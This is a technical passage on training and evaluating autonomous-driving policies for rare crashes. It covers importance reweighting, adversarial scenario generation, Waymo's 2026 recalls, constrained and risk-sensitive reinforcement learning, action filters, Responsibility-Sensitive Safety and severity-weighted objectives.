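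Reweighting works only if Q gives some probability to everything that matters under P, and if the developer can calculate the ratio of P to Q. The ratio is easy to calculate when the only change is how often the simulator draws each type of recorded scene. For example, if construction zones make up 1% of the recordings and 20% of the training scenes, each construction-zone scene gets a weight of 0.05. The developer can't calculate the ratio for a situation if nobody knows how common it is.

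### Curricula and domain randomisation

A curriculum changes the training distribution over time, usually from easy scenes to hard ones. At stage k, training maximises the average return under that stage's distribution Qₖ. If the last stage uses ordinary traffic and runs long enough, the earlier stages mainly affect how quickly the policy learns and whether it stops improving too early. If training ends on the hardest scenes, the policy adapts to them.

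Domain randomisation addresses uncertainty about the simulator itself. The developer doesn't know the exact grip of the tyres or the delay in the brakes, so the simulator draws such settings from a wide range in each episode. If ξ stands for the settings and U for the distribution they come from, the objective is

E_{ξ∼U}[J(θ, ξ)],

where J(θ, ξ) is the expected return with settings ξ. The developer hopes that the real car's settings lie within the range. The random friction and steering multipliers in the Tartu project are examples.

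The drawback of randomisation is that a policy has to suit every setting it can't tell apart. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², and 50 metres if it can brake at only 4 m/s². A policy that can't detect the difference, and is penalised heavily for crashing, has to allow about 50 metres even on dry roads. A network with memory can do better by estimating the grip from how the car responded to its last few commands. Reweighting rarely helps here, because it requires the true distribution of ξ, and developers randomise because they don't know it.

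### Background agents that attack

In adversarial training, a generator changes the behaviour of other road users to make the policy fail. If ψ stands for the generator's weights and φ′ for a scenario it produces from an ordinary one, the two sides play a game with the objective

max_θ min_ψ E[J(θ, φ′)].

This formula does not account for how often people behave dangerously. A manoeuvre that happens once a century counts as much as a daily one if the generator can produce it, which makes the method similar to the worst-case objectives of robust optimisation. Feng and colleagues record how improbable each attack by their background vehicles is, so a tester can correct for that improbability. A generator that only searches for failures does not allow this correction.

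Do and colleagues warn that a scene generator may exploit loopholes in the simulator or settle on a few kinds of attack that work. When the policy is still weak, it fails in nearly every scene, so a failure does little to show which scenes to generate next. Two crashes can also get the same score even if one happened because the policy detected an oncoming car too late and the other because it steered unsteadily around the car.

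Their system, SPHINX, therefore diagnoses the policy before generating any scenes. It records which parts of the image influenced a decision, how uncertain the decision was and how much the commands fluctuated. A vision-language model turns this record into a written diagnosis, which a language model uses to plan new scenes. For example, a policy that detects a stationary bus but doesn't brake is given more training scenes with obstacles. Do and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness over existing generators.

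### Crashes nobody could avoid

Suppose a truck will hit the ego vehicle whatever action the policy takes. Every action then has the same return, −r, which acts like a constant baseline and adds nothing to the gradient on average, though it still adds noise to any particular batch. With a penalty of 50 and a policy that turns half the time, each unavoidable crash moves the gradient estimate by 25 in a random direction. If one episode in a hundred ends in such a crash, the variance in the left-turn example rises from 3.23 to about 9.5. A baseline removes this noise only if the critic can predict the crash.

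When the penalty grows with impact speed, as in Gigaflow and Tartu, a policy can learn to brake even when it can't avoid the crash, because braking reduces the penalty. Many crashes also become unavoidable only at a certain moment. A car already in a junction may have no escape, but it could have stayed out, and training makes the policy less likely to enter.

Training against adversarial drivers in every episode can make a policy too cautious. If every oncoming driver in the left-turn example accelerates, turning into a gap of less than 5 seconds always causes a crash, and the policy learns to refuse those gaps. If the generator can also produce drivers fast enough to close an 8-second gap, the only safe policy is never to turn. Although correct for the simulated traffic, that policy would be useless in a city where only 1% of drivers accelerate.

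### Choosing attacks a policy can learn from

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignADV, a training method meant to keep attacks dangerous while removing the hopeless ones. The generator takes a recorded scene and replaces one vehicle's future path. A motion-forecasting network proposes 32 paths, and a program picks one that is plausible and likely to hit the ego vehicle, given how the current policy drives.

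To find out which paths leave an escape, Mei and colleagues have a hand-written expert driver attempt each scene. The scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then retrain the generator by direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models. Each training example pairs a solvable path a with an unsolvable path b from the same scene, and the loss is

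−log σ( β [ log G(a)/G₀(a) − log G(b)/G₀(b) ] ),

where G is the probability that the generator gives a path, G₀ the probability before retraining, σ the logistic function and β = 0.05. The loss falls as the generator shifts probability from b to a. If none of the 32 paths is solvable, the preferred path is one on which the expert gets further.

Before retraining, 606 of roughly 15,000 candidate paths (4%) were unsolvable, and afterwards only 20 were. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so by that measure the attacks were as dangerous as before. Because the program picks the most threatening of 32 candidates, the unsolvable share among the attacks it used before retraining was probably higher than 4%.

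Unlike any real driver, the expert knows the true future positions of every other vehicle. In the left-turn example, it would let the drivers who are about to accelerate go past and would turn in front of the others, so every attack would count as solvable. A policy that can't see the driver's intention has to refuse all of those gaps to be safe. Filtering out unsolvable attacks therefore doesn't rule out timid driving. The expert can also fail where a better driver would succeed, because it brakes or accelerates in response to threats but never swerves.

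AlignADV also selects the scenes the policy trains on. Every 25,000 steps, a second network predicts the probability p̂ that the current policy would succeed in each scene, and the program draws each scene with probability proportional to 1 − p̂. A scene with a predicted success rate of 40% therefore comes up six times as often as one with 90%. The prediction uses the policy's actions in 149 fixed test situations, its intended actions at moments from an earlier drive through the scene, and estimates from several critics. In the tenth of scenes with the lowest predicted success rates, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Without the 149 test situations, which the paper treats as a main contribution, the figure was still 87.4%.

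A scene the policy can never survive has p̂ near zero and gets the highest possible weight, so this sampler depends on the solvability filter to remove such scenes. Weights of p̂(1 − p̂) would be low for both impossible and easy scenes.

The share of episodes with fresh attacks rises from zero at the start of training to 90% at the halfway point, and stays there. The final objective is the average return over this changing mix. Mei and colleagues do not reweight episodes to restore the original mix, so only testing can show how the attacks affect ordinary driving. The researchers trained on 382 recorded Waymo scenes of 9 seconds each and tested on another 98.

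| Training scenes | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes under attack | Route completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Unfiltered attacks, random order | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks, random order | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty scores | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
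| Solvable attacks, past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| Solvable attacks, predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

AlignADV had the lowest crash rates and completed the most of each route. Crash rates in ordinary driving varied by 1 to 3 percentage points between training runs, so the improvement of about 1 point from making the attacks solvable could be chance. The full method's improvement of about 4 points over unfiltered attacks is more convincing.

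Mei and colleagues say that unsolvable attacks make policies overly conservative, but their results don't show this. The policy trained on unfiltered attacks completed slightly more of its ordinary routes than the one trained on recorded traffic. Mei and colleagues didn't report speeds or waiting times, which would show excess caution more directly.

AlignADV took about 564,000 simulation steps to get its ordinary crash rate below 16%, 40.6% fewer than training on unfiltered attacks. That count covers only the policy's training. Running the expert through 15,000 candidate scenes would take around a million more steps if every scene ran to the end, though each of those steps takes less computation because the expert isn't being trained.

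Even the best policy crashed in about one in eight ordinary scenes after training for at most a million steps, or 28 hours of driving. Gigaflow, tested in another simulator on scenes from the same company's recordings, collided in 0.43% of them. The experiment therefore shows what helps a policy that still drives badly, and the benefit may be different for one that crashes once in thousands of scenes.

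### A simulator that is wrong about one driver in a hundred

Errors in a simulator can change which policy training selects. Take the left-turn example with a crash penalty of 200, and suppose the simulator makes 0.1% of oncoming drivers accelerate when the true figure is 1%. For thresholds between 3 and 5 seconds, the expected return is

J(g) = [(8 − g) − q(1 + r)(5 − g)] / 6,

where q is the proportion of drivers who accelerate.

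| | Simulator (q = 0.1%) | Road (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return at g = 3 | 0.766 | 0.163 |
| Expected return at g = 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Crash probability at g = 3 | 0.033% | 0.33% |
| Crash probability at g = 5 | 0 | 0 |

Training sets the threshold at 3 seconds. The simulator predicts a crash in one episode in 3,000, but on the road the car crashes in one in 300. Training in a correct simulator would have set the threshold at 5 seconds, and the car would not have crashed. For a fixed policy, the same error would have made only the crash estimate wrong.

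With this penalty, training picks 3 seconds whenever the simulated proportion is below 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the simulation only has to underestimate the true proportion by slightly more than a factor of two, not tenfold. Such an error is easy to make, because a developer who recorded 300 oncoming drivers at junctions like this one would have about a 5% chance of seeing none of them accelerate.

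Simulator errors that cancel on average can still make the trained policy less safe. Suppose 1% of drivers accelerate at each of two equally busy junctions, but the simulator uses 0.4% for one and 1.6% for the other. Its average is right, but the policy learns to accept dangerous gaps at the junction where the simulator underestimates the risk. Training favours actions that look better in simulation than they are, so the simulator's crash estimate for the trained policy tends to be too low.

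### Where the errors come from

Other road users are one source of difference between training episodes and the road. Gigaflow's record is much worse in Waymax than in its own simulator, which gives a rough idea of how much this source matters. Because both are simulators, the comparison isn't direct evidence about the road.

Small errors in the simulator's physics matter when the policy leaves little margin. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² in the simulator and stops 2 metres short of an obstacle. If the real road allows only 6 m/s², the same manoeuvre ends with the car hitting the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

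Training often removes the margin because keeping one takes time. In the left-turn example, the policy accepts gaps as short as 3 seconds, below which drivers who merely hold their speed become dangerous. If the real sensors overestimate every gap by 0.1 seconds, the car accepts true gaps of 2.9 seconds, and its crash probability rises from 0.33% to 1.5%. A policy trained with the same sensor error would have kept a larger margin.

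The last source is conditions that nobody included. If flooded roads never appear in training, they have zero probability under Q, and no weighting can bring them back. A generator such as the Waymo World Model can add them, along with tornadoes, but it doesn't determine how often to sample them. The crash probability is

P(crash) = Σ_c P(c) P(crash | c),

where c is a condition such as dry road, flood or tornado. A good generator helps with the second factor. The first has to come from elsewhere, such as weather records and the company's rules about when its cars drive. If a car crashes in half of all floods, sampling floods in 1% of episodes adds 0.5% to the measured crash probability. If floods really occur in one episode in a million, they add 0.00005%. The higher frequency may be sensible for training, but an unweighted crash rate from that training mix would be wrong by a factor of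 10,000 for floods.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved heavy rain and roadworks, which are ordinary conditions for a human driver. The space for the cause is blank in the filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, so they don't show whether simulation or training was at fault.

On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater swept the car into a creek in San Antonio and that crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

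Adding more images of floods to the training data would not necessarily have prevented this, because the car had detected the water and then chosen the wrong action. Waymo had shown a generated flooded street in its World Model announcement two months earlier. Even with simulated floods, training still needs a reward that scores stopping higher than driving on slowly.

Waymo's first remedy used weather rules and map changes to restrict where and when the cars drive. In the trajectory formula, this changes the distribution of starting situations but not the policy. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6.

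The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six, on April 11 and 19, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned roadworks. In the other seven, all on May 18, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. The filing attributes these seven to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

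Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week at the time, so the listed events occurred about once per 200,000 trips. At that rate, a million simulated trips drawn from ordinary traffic would contain about five such failures, which is a good reason to oversample construction zones. The rate per freeway trip was presumably higher, since many trips never use a freeway. The events also clustered, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software can all fail at the same closure, so testers who treat such trips as independent will overstate the precision of the estimated rate.

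The remedy for construction zones did change the driving software, and every affected car had the update by June 29. It was meant to make the cars recognise the zones better, give them more priority and slow down in them. The problem came back in the autumn. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury. Three of the entries came after Waymo tightened its operating limits again on November 6.

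California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes on November 19. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

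A separate recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. In May, a Waymo car stopped for an officer's signal, then lost sight of him behind crossing vehicles. Once they had passed, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software had not reliably kept applying the instruction while the officer was hidden, Tiền Phong reports. A simulator that always gives the policy the positions and signals of everyone nearby, hidden or not, could not reproduce this failure.

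## Constraints and risk measures in place of a plain average

A crash penalty sets how many completed turns make up for one crash, and the crash probability follows from that choice. The developer can instead limit crashes directly, train on the worst outcomes rather than the average, or write safety rules that the network can't override.

### A limit on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost cₜ as well as a reward. Training looks for the weights θ that

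maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ b, where C(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ].

J is the expected return, C the expected total cost, and b a limit that the developer chooses. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size λ:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − b).

The program alternates between two updates. It changes θ to raise L, and then it changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(θ) − b)),

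where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while the policy stays within it.

In the left-turn example, suppose a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, without discounting, so that C is the crash probability. A limit of 0.1% gives 0.01(5 − g)/6 = 0.001, so the threshold g is 4.4 seconds and the car turns in 60% of episodes. No fixed penalty selects this threshold, because the best threshold jumps from 3 to 5 seconds at a penalty of 99.

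This also makes the multiplier unstable. If the program finds the best threshold after every change in λ, the threshold jumps back and forth between 3 and 5 seconds. It is at 3 seconds for about 30% of the updates, so the crash probability averages the required 0.1%. But a developer who stops training and keeps the latest network gets a crash probability of either 0.33% or zero.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a constrained method at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The cost covers both actual and predicted crashes. At each step, a program projects the paths of the ego vehicle and the others, assuming that the others keep their speed and rate of turn, and enlarges all the vehicles by 20–50%. Any overlap adds a cost that grows with the ego vehicle's speed. A second critic learns to estimate the expected future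 cost of each action. If the estimate exceeds 0.05, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the estimate falls below that limit.

On left turns, this system crashed or left the road in 2.8% of episodes. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did so in 17.4% with a Lagrangian constraint and in 17.6% with a simple penalty for getting close to other vehicles, so using the constraint instead of the penalty made almost no difference. The system also had a new network that uses attention to pick out the relevant vehicles. In a separate comparison, plain SAC had a rate of 20.4%. Adding only the safety components reduced it to 13.2%, while adding only the attention network reduced it to 4.8%. Most of the improvement on left turns therefore came from the attention network.

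### Training on a cost that is nearly always zero

A constraint can fail because the program rarely encounters the cost it is supposed to limit. Li and Okhrin (2025) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. Their cost was based on the risk to everyone on the road, with risk defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm. It was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes.

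The remedy is prioritised experience replay. The program stores past steps and trains more often on those where the critics' predictions of reward or cost were most wrong. It then gives these steps smaller weights, as in importance sampling, to correct for the extra repetitions. This method can train on a rare event many times, whereas PPO discards it after one iteration.

Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenes and tested on another 75. The table shows the average estimated risk to other road users. The cost limit was 0.6 for the methods that use one.

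| Training | Risk to others |
|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 |
| Risk cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 |
| Constraint without prioritised replay | 0.165 |
| Constraint without memory in the network | 0.213 |
| Constraint with replay and memory | 0.071 |

Here too, the constraint worked no better than a penalty until the researchers improved something else. When the cost limit in training was 1.0, only the full version stayed within it. The results vary widely between scenes, and they measure the same estimated risk that training was meant to reduce, so they don't show how much the crash rate would fall.

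### A limit on the probability of failure

Expected cost equals crash probability only in special cases. Suppose every step within a metre of another car has a cost of 1. One episode with 100 such steps then counts as much as 100 episodes with one each. Discounting also distorts the total. Leng and colleagues train with γ = 0.99 and five decisions a second, so a cost 20 seconds into an episode counts for 37% of its value.

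A chance constraint limits the probability itself. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

P(sₜ is in the safe set at every step) ≥ 1 − δ.

An episode counts as a failure once, however many unsafe steps it contains. If G is 1 for an episode that stays safe throughout and 0 otherwise, the gradient of this probability is

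∇P(safe) = E[G Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

Chen and colleagues present this as the first explicit gradient for such constraints. The gradient has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, with G in place of the return, so existing training methods can use it.

Maximising J(θ) + λ[P(safe) − (1 − δ)] with a fixed λ does not enforce the limit. In that case δ only adds a constant, which has no effect on the best policy, and λ acts as an ordinary crash penalty. The program has to adjust λ as before, and the adjustment is noisy. If the policy crashes in exactly 0.1% of episodes, about 37% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no crash. After each of those batches, the program lowers λ even though the policy is already at its limit.

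A limit on the average risk across episodes also allows individual decisions that are much riskier. With g = 4.4, the car accepts a gap of 4.5 seconds, where its crash risk is 1%, ten times the limit. If the developer applies the 0.1% limit to each decision instead, the car must refuse every gap under 5 seconds. The action correction of Leng and colleagues similarly limits the expected cost of each action.

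### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the return that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. At α = 1, this is the ordinary expected return. As α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible return.

In the left-turn example with a crash penalty of 50, a third of the worst 1% of episodes at g = 3 are crashes, which return −50. In the rest the car waits and gets 0, so the CVaR is about −16.7. At g = 5 there are no crashes and the worst 1% all return 0, so the CVaR is 0. It is also 0 at every higher threshold, including 8 seconds, at which the car never turns. CVaR therefore ranks g = 3 below g = 5 but doesn't distinguish g = 5 from never turning.

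The result changes if the program computes CVaR separately for each decision, after the car has observed the gap. With a 6-second gap, turning always returns 1 and waiting returns 0, so the car turns. With a 4-second gap, the worst 1% of outcomes after turning are all crashes, so the car waits. The best threshold is then 5 seconds.

Doing this requires a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, an early example from Apple, approximate the distribution by a normal curve, for which

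CVaR_α = μ − σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. This avoids sampling the tail, but a crash makes the true distribution nothing like a normal curve. For a turn into a 4-second gap, the formula gives about −13, and the true CVaR at 1% is −50.

The paper prints the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α), which is incorrect if α is the fraction of worst outcomes. At α = 0.01 it gives 0.79 instead of 2.67, and at α = 1 it gives 0.29 instead of 0. If the experiments used the printed version, a lower α still means more caution, but α = 0.02 does not correspond to the worst 2% of outcomes.

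Tang and colleagues trained one network that takes α as an input, so a developer can set how cautiously it drives after training. In their simulator, other drivers randomly yield, ignore the ego vehicle or accelerate. A collision gives a reward of −50. The group first tried a penalty of 1,000, but the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. They ran 100 trials in the training traffic and 100 in each of six settings with faster or denser traffic.

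| Policy | Left-turn crashes, training traffic | Left-turn crashes, changed traffic | Merge crashes, changed traffic | Merges completed, changed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| CVaR, α = 1 | 15% | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| PPO | 4% | 15–49% | 24–40% | 59–76% |
| D4PG | 2% | 1–5% | 8–14% | 86–92% |

D4PG also predicts the distribution of returns, but maximises the average. On left turns, the cautious policy completed every trial without a crash, even in traffic it hadn't trained on. (A policy with a true crash rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials.) On merges, the policy trained with the same setting completed every trial in the training traffic but almost none in the changed traffic. DDPG, which the method extends, completed 95–99% of merges in the changed traffic and crashed in 1–5%. An intermediate setting, α =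 0.6, reduced crashes to 0–2% but also reduced completed merges to 70–94%.

The comparison with α = 1 exaggerates the benefit of CVaR. Training with α = 1 is supposed to maximise the plain average, as DDPG does, but the resulting policy crashed on 15% of left turns in the training traffic, while the DDPG policy crashed on none.

### The worst case

A worst-case objective ignores probabilities and assumes the most harmful behaviour in an admitted set B:

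maximise over π the minimum over b in B of J(π, b),

where J(π, b) is the return when the other road users behave according to b. Adversarial training is one way to search for the solution. As with CVaR, it is more useful to apply the minimum at each decision, since the worst outcome over whole episodes is 0 for every left-turn policy that never crashes.

If B contains only drivers who yield or hold their speed, the car can accept any gap of 3 seconds or more. Adding the driver who accelerates raises the threshold to 5 seconds, whether such drivers make up 1% of traffic or one in a billion. As in adversarial training, including a driver who can close any gap rules out turning altogether. The developer no longer has to estimate how common each behaviour is, but still has to judge which behaviours are too unlikely to include, even if no probability appears in the objective.

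### Filters that correct the network's actions

An action filter, or shield, checks what the network proposes and changes it if it breaks a rule. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combine CVaR over the worst 25% of returns with a filter called a control barrier function. For each nearby vehicle, a program computes a margin

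h = (distance between centres)² − (required distance)².

In its simplest form, the rule requires the next margin to be at least (1 − κ)h, where κ is between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it never becomes negative. The filter finds the smallest change to the network's acceleration and steering that satisfies the rule for every vehicle and for the edges of the road.

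This guarantee requires a correct prediction of the next margin. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and a small network estimates the resulting error. Li and colleagues also relax the rule when five separately trained critics agree about the risk and tighten it when they disagree. They set the rule to be looser than the standard one for all but the most uncertain 5% of decisions. Under the looser rule, the margin can become negative even if the prediction is exact. They accept this weaker guarantee to avoid needless braking.

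On left turns in dense simulated traffic, 7.9% of episodes with the combined CVaR and filter method ended in a collision or another violation, compared with 23.1% for a Lagrangian method and 35.3% for plain SAC. The car averaged 6.7 m/s, compared with 8.1 m/s for the Lagrangian method. These comparisons don't separate the effect of CVaR from the filter's. The 7.9% rate also shows that a filter with a mathematical guarantee can still fail often when traffic doesn't match its assumptions.

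### Desires and a planner

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a more complete separation to address the problem that learning from rare crashes takes at least 1/p episodes. A trained network handles comfort and negotiation by choosing "desires", such as a target speed, a position across the road, and which vehicles to give way to. A conventional planner, which involves no learning, then handles safety by looking for a path that fits these desires and satisfies hard constraints.

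In the left-turn example, the network might select a gap of 3.5 seconds, and the planner would block the turn until there was a gap of at least 5 seconds. The reward then no longer has to include crashes, which removes the huge penalty and the noise it causes.

However, a network trained with the planner in place may not learn to avoid dangerous actions itself. If the planner blocks every turn into a gap under 5 seconds, choosing such a turn has the same result as waiting, so the gradient contains no information about the danger. If the developer later relaxes the rule to 4 seconds, the network may start turning into gaps of 4 to 5 seconds without ever having trained on the consequences.

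### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The split leaves open what the hard constraints should be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

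Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car can brake. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

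d = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 ≈ 39 metres.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake at b or more. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility. A car that follows these rules can still be in a crash, but it is not the cause under the model's definition.

The main objection is that the guarantee holds only under assumptions about perception and other drivers. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can be at the permitted distance, respond exactly as the rules require, and still hit it at about 42 km/h. Perception errors can also cause crashes. If a left-turning car's sensors again overestimate each gap by 0.1 seconds, a fixed 5-second rule lets it accept true gaps of 4.9 seconds, and it crashes about once in 6,000 episodes.

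Defenders of RSS reply that no car can avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if another driver swerves into it. They see the explicit assumptions as an advantage, since regulators and companies can debate a value for B but can't inspect the equivalent assumption inside a network. They treat perception as a separate statistical problem. The 2017 paper proposes several independent sensing systems, each needing much less test data than a single system with the same overall reliability.

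Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but the argument about perception depends strongly on sensors failing independently. Heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time, so the probability that both fail may be much higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

### Where rare events still matter

The table compares the policies that each method selects in the left-turn example, using a crash penalty of 50 where the method needs one.

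| Objective or rule | Best threshold | Turns attempted | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 3 s | 83% | 0.33% |
| Crash probability of at most 0.1% per episode | 4.4 s | 60% | 0.1% |
| Crash risk of at most 0.1% per decision | 5 s | 50% | 0 |
| CVaR over whole episodes, worst 1% | any from 5 s up | 0–50% | 0 |
| CVaR at each decision, worst 1% | 5 s | 50% | 0 |
| Worst case, drivers yield or hold speed | 3 s | 83% | 0.33% |
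| Worst case, drivers may also accelerate | 5 s | 50% | 0 |
| Fixed rule against turning into gaps under 5 s | 5 s | 50% | 0 |

Limits on cost, limits on probability and CVaR all still require estimating rare events. By the hundred-crash rule, checking a probability limit of 0.1% takes about 100,000 ordinary episodes.

CVaR gives crashes more weight but doesn't make them easier to find. If only one driver in 10,000 accelerated, turning into a 4-second gap would have a CVaR of 0.49 at α = 1%, and the car would accept the gap, because 99% of the worst 1% of outcomes would still be safe turns. The critic may also be too coarse to represent rare crashes. Li and colleagues represent the distribution of returns by 32 values. If these are evenly spaced percentiles, the lowest is at about 1.6%, so even a well-trained critic could largely miss a 1% risk of a crash.

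Training with worst-case objectives or hard rules doesn't require crash frequencies, but designers must choose limits on other drivers' behaviour, such as how hard they brake. A few hundred recorded emergency stops may not include the hardest ones, so a braking limit based on them could be too low. Estimating how often the finished car will crash also requires data on how often drivers exceed the limits and how often the sensors are wrong, which, like crashes, are rare.

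## What crash probability leaves out

Policies tested on the same distribution of episodes can be ranked by crash probability, with the lowest counted as the safest. This ranking doesn't measure usefulness, because a car that never moves comes first. It would rank policies correctly by safety if all crashes were alike and only crashes mattered. One way to test this is to compare policies that crash equally often but differ in one other respect, such as how hard they hit or whom they hit. If there is a good reason to prefer one of them, crash probability has left something out.

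### The speed of the impact

Crash probability doesn't measure how severe a crash is. Two policies that each hit one pedestrian per million kilometres have the same crash probability, even if one has always braked almost to a stop before impact and the other hits people at full speed.

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and hurried into the road between that car and the SUV ahead. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

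Waymo put the impact speed at 6 mph. It claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), a press report. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

A crash indicator equals 1 at all of these speeds. The table compares it with three other penalties, each scaled to equal 1 for a 6 mph impact.

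| Penalty | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash indicator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gigaflow's penalty at the maximum collision weight | 1 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Impact speed | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Impact speed squared | 1 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

Gigaflow's crash penalty grows with speed, but at the maximum weight it has a fixed part of 3 points, and a speed of 17 mph adds only 0.76. An agent with that setting therefore has little reason to brake once it can't avoid a crash. The energy of an impact is proportional to the square of the speed. None of these penalties models injury, which also depends on the victim's age, the shape of the car and how the person falls.

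A plain count of collisions also includes many trivial ones. According to Waymo's public safety data, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of the company's reported collisions. This figure leaves out collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

### Choosing a severity function

The obvious remedy is to weight each outcome by how bad it is. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes the expected severity of a manoeuvre X as

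f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x and s(x) is the severity of each.

In his example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which is certain to cause a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which would cause a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. There is no crash if the bus swerves back, which is unlikely, and a severe crash if it doesn't.

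Suppose the bus swerves back with probability 10%, a moderate crash has a severity of 10 and a severe one 30. Squeezing past has the lowest crash probability, at 90% compared with 100% for the other two manoeuvres. But its expected severity is 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 10 for the head-on crash. A policy that minimises crash probability would therefore squeeze past, even though the expected severity is 2.7 times that of the head-on crash.

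The result depends on the severity weights. If a severe crash counted as 11 instead of 30, squeezing past would have an expected severity of 9.9 and would be the best choice. Goodall considers the outcomes and their probabilities the most technically difficult part of the formula, and the severity s the most morally difficult.

The same change can be made to the training objective. Let hᵢ be the injury to person i in an episode. The expected harm of a policy with weights θ is

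H(θ) = E[Σᵢ s(hᵢ)],

and the designer replaces the crash term −p(θ)r with −λH(θ), where λ sets how much harm counts against progress. Someone has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, and whether a crash that injures five people counts five times. H(θ) counts each person, but Waymo's safety data classify each crash by its worst injury, so five serious injuries in one crash count once. Weighting by severity also makes the sampling problem worse, because the outcomes with the largest weights are the rarest.

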